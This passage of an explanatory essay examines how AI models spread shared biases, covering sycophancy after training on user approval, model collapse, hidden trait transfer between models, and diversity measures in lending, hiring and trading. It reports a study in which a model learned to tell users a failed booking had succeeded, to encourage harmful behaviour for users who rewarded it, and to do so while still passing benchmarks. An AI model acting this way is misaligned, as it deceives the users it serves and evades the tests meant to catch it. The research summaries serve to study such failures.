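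In that first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for flattery before each launch and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. This is the company's own account, and it called its view of the causes an early assessment.

### A habit that outlasted its cause

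A flaw can take a long time to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked them to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. This didn't seem alarming, and the investigation went no further until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common.

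The second investigation found that answers in the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could choose, made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. The reward signal for that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, although training had rewarded the mentions only when those instructions were present. It also describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as training examples and so pass its habits on to the next model.

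OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it picked up the habit from training examples that contained many mentions of goblins. Employees noticed as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction that hid the habit without removing it from the model.

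Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. It is harder to tell whether a model gives women more cautious career advice than men, because there is no single word to search for and each user sees only her own advice.

### When users ask for a model back

Complaints can also work against a correction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days the company agreed to keep it for paying customers (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style that some users had become attached to. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day.

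The protest doesn't show that people wanted the bias itself. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April, and OpenAI (2026) says that some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. They may have valued warmth more than false agreement. But a developer that tracks complaints would see the same protest either way. According to The Decoder, OpenAI presents GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as successors that reflect feedback from GPT-4o users.

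Users' opinions are still the best evidence on some questions, such as whether an answer is irritating. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflects user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow, where problems don't always show up in benchmarks. Users' opinions are weaker evidence of whether an answer is true, because the model may have misled them.

### What training on approval can produce

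Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training could go. In repeated rounds, they let a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users and trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, and the researchers designed some to reward harmful answers.

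In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave honest reports of it low ratings. After training, the model often told them the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the users who would reward encouragement.

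When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. A tester who tried 50 random users would have a 36% chance of missing all of them. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

The repairs worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved benchmark scores. Using a model judge to filter out bad conversations helped more, but in the booking setting it replaced false confirmations with subtler attempts to put users off. There, the filter removed the form of the bias it could detect but left the incentive in place.

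Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they chose situations where they expected trouble. The GPT-4o update later showed a milder form of the same problem in a real product. Researchers have since studied when training on approval increases flattery, and how much models flatter before that training.

### Where the flattery comes from

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training on human preferences mathematically. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer y by

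e^(βr(y)),

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward for the answer and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time, and agreeing always earns 0.5 more than correcting her. With β = 1, agreement rises to 52%, and with β = 3, to 75%. If correcting earns 0.5 more, agreement falls to 29% and 13%. The same procedure can therefore remove a bias or amplify it, depending on which kind of answer the reward favours.

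The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before this training. A model that starts at 1% would reach about 4% at β = 3 under the same biased reward. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training on preferences can amplify a tendency but doesn't create it. They propose penalizing agreement just enough to keep flattery from rising above its level before this training.

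Human ratings favoured agreement to different degrees in the three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the winner was more agreeable than the loser 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

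The datasets differed most when users made moral claims that didn't hold up. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Changing who gives the ratings, and what the company asks them to judge, could therefore change whether retraining pushes models towards or away from agreeing with users. A model did the grading, though its judgments matched people's on about 92% of the examples they checked.

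Retraining on better ratings may still miss most of the problem. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models, using three benchmarks. On average, the models were as sycophantic after learning from example answers, before any preference training, as they were when training ended. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example-answer stage also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

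This fits Shapira and colleagues' account, since a modest reward for agreement would add little to a model that already agrees most of the time. It also means a company can respond to complaints by changing the last stage of training and leave the source of the bias in the earlier data. Larger companies' models wrote many of those example answers, and Yang and colleagues can't rule out that preference training had already made those models flattering. If it had, several developers could pick up one company's bias from its models' well-written answers.

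Developers can also try to remove flattery from the reward model, the model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this by deleting the internal pattern that separated agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing. The five reward models then switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one less often in 17 of 20 tests. But one model's rate on mathematics questions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

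Some of the bias arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before her question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. Personalization therefore gives users different answers but biases them all towards what each user already thinks.

### When models learn from text that models wrote

Retraining on new web text could correct a model even if its users don't, because people keep writing about what they see. But the more of that text models generate, the more a new model learns from its predecessors. In the worst case, this leads to model collapse, in which models trained on generated data get steadily worse.

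Retraining a model on its own output loses rare information first. Suppose a disease appears in one medical text in a thousand. If a model learns this rate correctly and writes 1,000 new texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A second model trained only on those texts would never learn of it, and neither would any later model in the chain. As rare patterns disappear, common ones make up more of the text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and co-authors reported in *Nature* that a language model retrained repeatedly on its own output eventually answered a prompt about medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits.

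Those experiments replaced the old data with generated data each time. That same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied that developers usually add new data to the old, and that keeping the original data limits the damage. To see why, suppose each model estimates one number, such as the average default rate of freelancers, from all its data, then generates the next batch around that estimate. Each batch is the same size and adds some random error.

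If every batch replaces the last, the random errors pile up, and after n rounds the variance is n times that of the first model. If every batch joins the earlier ones, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so it moves the estimate by 1/n of its error. The variance is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, the same limit that Gerstgrasser and co-authors prove for a standard statistical model.

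Keeping the earlier data doesn't remove a bias that was there from the start. If the original texts give a default rate of 9% when the true rate is 5%, every later batch centres on 9%, and so does the average of all of them. A bias that each model adds when it writes can even grow. If every batch differs from the model's estimate by δ in the same direction, the nth batch shifts the average by δ/n, and the sum of these shifts grows without limit, though slowly.

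| Rounds | Variance, old data replaced | Variance, old data kept | Original bias, old data kept | Added bias, old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 points | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 4 points | 1.9δ |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 4 points | 4.2δ |

A developer tracking overall quality would reasonably conclude from the third column that retraining on generated text was safe. The limit on amplification that Taori and Hashimoto found does not apply here, because it requires new human examples in each round and this model gets none after the first.

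Estimates of how much new web text comes from AI vary with what they count. The search-marketing software company Ahrefs ran a detector on about 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and found some AI-written text in about three quarters of them, but very few seemed to be entirely AI-written. The marketing firm Graphite estimated, also in 2025, that AI was producing about half of new English-language articles. Detectors make mistakes, and both firms counted unread pages the same as popular ones. Neither figure measures the share of AI text in any company's training data, since developers filter what they collect.

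New human text also helps only if it is independent of models. A journalist who visits a freelancers' cooperative and counts unpaid loans adds evidence that no model had. If she instead asks a chatbot how risky freelancers are and rewrites the answer in her own words, her text repeats the model's error, and a detector for AI-generated text would probably not flag it.

### What filters can miss

Developers can filter out generated text, or keep it and remove the parts that carry an unwanted trait, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. Filtering works best when the trait is visible in the text, but Alex Cloud and co-authors showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text that doesn't visibly contain it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain sequence and trained a second model on the rest. The second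 model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

This happened only when both models came from the same base model or nearly identical ones, because such models start with the same or similar internal settings. Training one to imitate the other's output, on any subject, moves its settings towards the other's, which also transfers unrelated traits. A model with different starting settings processes the same numbers differently and learns only what they plainly contain.

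A company that uses its last model to write examples for a new one built on the same base could pass on a bias that no filter can find. The same could happen among firms that adapt one popular open model and train on each other's output. Using a rival's model to write the examples would prevent this, but the new model could still learn mistakes that appear in the text itself. Cloud and co-authors trained on the output of a single model that had been deliberately given a trait, so their result is weak evidence about ordinary web text from many sources.

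Model judges can filter for meaning as well as for words, but only for biases they don't share. Training only on text from before chatbots became common would keep out their influence, but also everything people have learned since, including corrections to errors in the older text.

### Whether people's preferences have moved

Retraining on ratings relies on raters whose views don't come from the model. Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted towards a biased network's judgments of faces, which shows that people can absorb a model's bias in a single session. If people who have absorbed it then rate the next version, its training data will contain the bias as if it were independent human judgment.

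Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out when this could trap a whole population in a false belief. In their model, N − 1 people each gather their own evidence about some quantity, and they consult one AI that learns from all of them. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI's opinion already includes their own, so everyone counts the same evidence twice. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. If

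(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group settles on a wrong answer. Below that level it finds the right one.

The left side is the factor by which old opinions gain weight on each trip from people to the AI and back. At 1.1, an opinion counts for 117 times its original weight after 50 trips, far outweighing new evidence, which arrives at a constant rate. People's early chance errors then become permanent. At 0.9, the old opinion shrinks to half a per cent of its original weight over the same number of trips, and the new evidence outweighs it. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1, but Qiu and colleagues note that real people may give less weight to an opinion as the group behind it grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns without people, both of which would pull the group back towards the truth.

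In a follow-up simulation, 100 people played by a small language model repeatedly consulted an AI that summarised their own views. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. The same model also played the AI, so its own leanings may have determined which extreme.

Their evidence from real users, about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models, is suggestive at best. By their main measure, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers compared heavy users with themselves over time, the effect on the main measure just missed statistical significance. People who raise fewer ideas with a chatbot also haven't necessarily come to believe anything false.

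Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run randomised trials. A company could keep a random group of users on an older model for several months after an update, then ask both groups to rate the same pairs of answers. If the updated group had come to prefer answers like the new model's, its ratings would no longer be independent evidence about that model. The company could compare the two groups' ratings to estimate how far its users had moved, and it would be safer to train on the ratings from the group that kept the older model.

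## Building in difference on purpose

A company that keeps some users on an older model gives them a slightly worse product to preserve independent evidence. Other organisations can make similar trade-offs by paying for a second model, keeping some decisions away from AI or protecting employees who disagree. Software engineers tested the basic idea in the 1980s, when they needed aircraft and railway programs that almost never failed.

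### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run at once, and the majority's answer is used. Producing N versions costs about N times as much as producing one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and the extra cost is worthwhile only if the versions fail on different inputs.

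Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work, then ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time, but on some inputs eight programs failed together. Even if each program had failed independently on one input in a hundred, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing on the same input at least once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000.

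Knight and Leveson, as quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, rejected independent failure at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, so professionals might have done better. But copying is an unlikely explanation for the joint failures. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

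Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programs can fail together without any copying. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. If its average is p, one version fails with probability p, and two separately written versions both fail with probability

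p² + variance of θ.

Suppose 10% of inputs each cause failure 10% of the time and the rest never do. Then p is 1%, and if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. The variance in difficulty across inputs adds 0.09%, so the true rate is 0.1%, ten times as high. The table varies how the difficulty is spread while keeping each version's overall failure rate at 1%. The last column assumes that versions that fail on the same input give the same wrong answer, as they must when the answer is yes or no.

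| Hard inputs | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Two versions both fail | Majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

In the bottom row, a vote does worse than a single version because most versions get the hard inputs wrong and outvote the ones that get them right. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition under which several versions are better than one. A shared bias belongs in the bottom row, since most models get the same cases wrong.

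*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make versions of a program better but also more alike. If every team fixes the faults that one set of tests reveals, the faults that remain are the ones those tests miss. AI providers that improve their models against the same benchmarks run a similar risk.

Engineers also can't assume that the remaining failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption for programs that must almost never fail. To be 95% sure that two versions fail together less than once in a million cases, engineers would have to run about three million cases without a joint failure.

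### Several vendors

A lender that buys credit scores from three vendors is in much the same position, with applicants in place of inputs. If all three vendors learned from credit files that leave out invoices, paid or unpaid, most of them will misjudge the same freelancers, and a majority vote will repeat the mistake. The lender pays three fees but gets independent signals only about applicants whom the vendors find hard to score for different reasons.

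Checking where models disagree can be more useful than having them vote. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two programs for the wing flaps and disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs differed. A lender could run two models and pay a loan officer to review the applicants on whom they disagree. If each model is wrong about 1% of applicants and both are wrong about 0.1%, they disagree about 1.8% of applicants, and those cases include 90% of each model's mistakes. If both are wrong about 0.5%, the officer reviews only 1% of applicants, and half of each model's mistakes never reach the officer.

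AI has made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with many programs written from one specification. But if one model writes them all, each version's chance of failing on a given input may be close to 0 or 1. If it were exactly 0 or 1 for every input, two versions would fail together as often as a single version fails.

Methods that differ in kind can fail together less often than independent methods would. If one method fails only within one tenth of inputs and another only within a different tenth, they never fail together. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller made this point in 1989 by extending Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions built in different ways. A credit score and an officer's review of a freelancer's invoices differ in kind, while two credit scores may not. AI systems can also differ in kind. *Ex Machina*,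 by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared language models with programs that learn by trial and error, both acting as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. The two types behaved in systematically different ways. The trial-and-error programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default.

### One ensemble for everyone

An ensemble combines several models' outputs into one decision. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a monoculture built on an ensemble could match or beat a polyculture. In one of their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates whose true quality they could only estimate. On average, the firms hired the weakest candidates when they all relied on the same single estimate, better ones when each used its own estimate, and slightly better ones still when all used the average of everyone's estimates. Averaging brings the firms' combined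 information into every hiring decision, whereas a decision based on one firm's estimate uses only a small part of it.

The ensemble also did well when firms hired repeatedly and learned from the results, losing less value to bad choices than the separate firms did and ending with about as few misjudged candidates.

The simulated errors were independent and had no shared bias, which is the best case for averaging. If the errors of twenty estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average would be about ten times as high as with independent errors.

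Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such an ensemble is practical. Combining hiring managers' judgments would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. If one firm's model uses a personality test and another's uses social media posts, a central vendor may find that collecting both isn't worth the expense. And once every firm can use the average, few may keep paying for the separate estimates that make it accurate.

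A company with only one dataset could instead train several models on it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how much this reduces the chance that every model misjudges the same person. The reduction depends on why a model misjudges her. Sometimes the cause is chance in training, such as the model's random starting settings. If 20% of training runs on that dataset misjudge her, three independent runs will all do so only 0.8% of the time.

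Retraining doesn't help an applicant if the data contain nobody like her. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that the model can learn about only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no one from that group. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 records and 1% with about 4,600, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid needing extra data in this way. They warn that in such cases running several models provides "false security" unless the models have independent data.

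They also prove that retraining reliably helps if the training method is replicable. A method is replicable if, with the same random settings, it gives nearly the same predictions whichever sample it learns from. Its mistakes then come mostly from the settings, so new settings give a misjudged person a fresh chance. But replicable methods need a lot of data, and for a small number of models it usually takes less data to train each on a separate part of the dataset.

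Splitting the data makes each model less accurate. Suppose a model trained on all the data wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, and one trained on half wrongly rejects 4%. If two lenders share the better model, 2% of good applicants get no loan from either. If each lender uses its own weaker model and the errors are independent, the figure is 0.16%. In practice it would be higher, because some applicants are harder to judge than others, which adds the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Applicants get a more independent second opinion, but each lender turns away twice as many good customers, so neither has much reason to split the data unless someone requires it.

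### Varying what automated traders do

Institutions can also vary how systems act on their opinions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), by the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli, simulated a market of 20 American stocks in which AI agents managed savings worth 5% of the market in the main case. The agents formed opinions about each stock, and many also followed a safety rule. Half of the agents reduced their shareholdings when prices became volatile, and 30% halved them after a loss of more than 15%. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

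| Change to the agents | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider and four small ones | No measurable change |
| Random variation in each agent's opinions | From no change to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different thresholds in different agents' safety rules | 52% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' total trading when it is unusually heavy | 27–59% smaller |
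| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Varying opinions didn't help because an agent that dislikes one company usually sells its shares and buys another's. Shared opinions therefore move money between stocks, while a safety rule takes money out of the market. If many agents have the same rule, they all sell on the same day, and the fall in prices sets off more selling. Adding random variation to opinions also cost clients between 0.4 and 2.3 percentage points a year, mainly because the agents traded far more.

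Having several providers protected the market when only one went wrong. When Kohli fed a falsely pessimistic signal to a provider that served 80% of the agents, the market fell by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the signal went to one of ten equal providers. But when every provider received the signal, the market fell by 1.2–1.3% regardless of the number of providers.

The trading rules reduce amplification in the earlier recursion. They don't correct anyone's opinion of a company, so they restore none of the four requirements. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients, and the combined rules cut the worst falls by 59–70% under 14 sets of assumptions. But a single client would rather sell first than wait her turn, so a platform or regulator would have to impose the rules on everyone.

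Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out arbitrageurs, who might buy when the agents sell or might sell ahead of them. Nobody yet has data on enough real AI-managed accounts to check the results.

### Challenger models and supervisors

A challenger model is a separately built model that a firm runs alongside the one in use. If the challenger only runs in the background, applicants rejected by the model in use still leave no repayment records, so the firm has to let the challenger make some real decisions.

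Suppose a lender gives the challenger 1,000 of its 20,000 applicants a year, and the challenger approves 60 freelancers whom the main model would have refused. The lender would need nearly six years to make the 350 or so loans that would show the main model's 9% estimate is wrong. Twenty such lenders that pooled their results could make the loans in under four months, though they would still have to wait for repayments. Each lender pays to build the challenger and bears the loss on any bad loans, but it gets an independent signal if it didn't train the challenger on the main model's past decisions.

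In 2011, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked for something similar in their guidance on model risk. They called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed, and said it depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence. Incentives and influence correspond closely to two of the four requirements, a reason to act and a route to the source, but competence doesn't guarantee an independent signal.

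Guidance of this kind addresses one bank at a time. Twenty banks could each hire good reviewers and run a challenger model, yet all buy their main model from the same vendor and their challenger from the same second vendor. Every bank would pass its own review, and no reviewer would be responsible for noticing that the other banks had made the same choice.

Kohli lists the Bank of England (2025), the Financial Stability Board (2024) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (2025) among those that have warned that AI could threaten financial stability through herding or concentration. Caixin Global's *Trading by Algorithm* (2025) reports that the securities commissions' organization warned in March 2025 about dependence on a few AI vendors, and that AI strategies in China bought heavily into the same semiconductor shares early that year.

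More recent statements emphasize other risks. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) describes Andrew Bailey's August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board and is governor of the Bank of England. According to Randall, the letter focuses on high valuations, borrowing by investors and cyber attacks. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has raised data quality and model bias, but as matters for each firm to manage. Canadian supervisors illustrated dependence on shared technology with the IT outage of July 2024, which cost about 5.4 billion dollars and, unlike a shared bias, was obvious to everyone.

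Supervisors who want to act on these warnings need to measure how similarly firms behave. Ross and colleagues recommend auditing how all deployed models behave together, as well as testing each one. Kohli's results suggest that the choice of measure matters. Across 240 simulated economies, the AI providers' market shares did not predict how severe later sell-offs would be, but an index built from the AI agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices explained 56% of the variation. Kohli shows that platforms could add up their clients' trades under encryption, so that the supervisor would see only the total. Firms would pay to report the data, and the supervisor would pay to analyse it. The supervisor would then have information that no single firm has, and the authority to make firms act on it.

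### People who disagree, and people who decide alone

An organisation can also appoint someone to argue against the model. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her co-authors compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which one member played devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups using any of the three versions of devil's advocate tested. Appointing a critic takes little more than that person's time, but the critic may have no evidence of their own. A chatbot asked to argue the other side may have the same problem, because its objections come from the same training as its first answer.

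Sincere dissenters need protection more than they need a title. In the earlier example, an analyst who was 60% sure that the consensus was wrong still did better by publishing the consensus forecast, because being wrong alone counted −10 for her career. If her employer reduced that penalty to −5, her own forecast would be worth −0.2 on average and the consensus −0.8, so she would publish what she believed. The employer would have to tolerate more mistakes that only its own analyst made. Reducing the penalty restores the incentive to act on an independent signal, but it doesn't help people who no longer have one.

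Groups that decide without AI can preserve such a signal. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a comparison of three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models were all correct or all incorrect about an image more often than a chance baseline predicted on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists' judgments showed no such racial disparity. Two doctors are a small sample, but they seem not to have shared the models' common bias.

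Keeping such a group can harm patients. Suppose a hospital assigns 500 of its 10,000 yearly scans to doctors who work without AI, and they are right 85% of the time instead of 90%. They would make 25 more mistakes a year. The hospital could instead have doctors record their own reading of those 500 scans before they see the model's. At five minutes each, this would take about 42 hours of doctors' time a year, and every patient would still benefit from the model. Either arrangement gives doctors practice and gives the hospital a comparison group.

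### Leaving some decisions to chance

Deliberate randomness also produces difference. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher Kathleen Creel's proposal that employers randomise part of their résumé screening, so that a shared algorithm doesn't shut the same people out everywhere. Creel argues that those people could reasonably reject a system that excludes them if there is an alternative with few drawbacks. Hedden and Raghavan reply that candidates differ in merit, so fairness may require giving jobs to the best. Their reply is weaker if the shared ranking is biased, because the people at the top may not be the best.

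A little randomness in lending can reduce the chance that every lender rejects the same applicant. Suppose twenty lenders use the same score, and each randomly approves 5% of applicants just below the cut-off. An applicant in that group who applies to all twenty has a 64% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95²⁰). This works only if the lenders draw separately. If the vendor made one draw and sent the result to all of them, her chance would still be 5%.

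If a lender approves 50 such loans of 10,000 each and loses an average of 2% on them, it loses 10,000 a year. If the score is wrong about these applicants, the loans make money instead, and the lender can see this in the repayments. This kind of randomness restores the independent signal because someone records the outcomes. The random opinions in Kohli's simulation increased trading but produced no record of outcomes.

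Lenders and employers can also focus their experiments on the candidates they know least about. A method called the upper confidence bound ranks candidates by the top of their plausible score range. If one candidate's estimated score is 70, give or take 5, and another's is 66, give or take 15, the method chooses the second, because 81 is higher than 75. As evidence about her accumulates, the margin shrinks and this advantage disappears. Hedden and Raghavan cite a test by Li and co-authors on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. In that test, the method picked a more demographically diverse group than rules that took the highest estimates, probably because the company knew less about minority candidates.

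Users may not want a system that experiments. Hedden and Raghavan point out that nobody buys a car that is probably worse in order to inform later buyers, and a recruiter may be just as unwilling to interview a candidate who is probably weaker. A hiring platform that experiments more than its rivals could therefore lose customers, even though every employer would benefit from what it learned. People who ignore recommendations or like taking risks explore without anyone having to organise or pay for it, but there may be fewer of them as recommendations improve.
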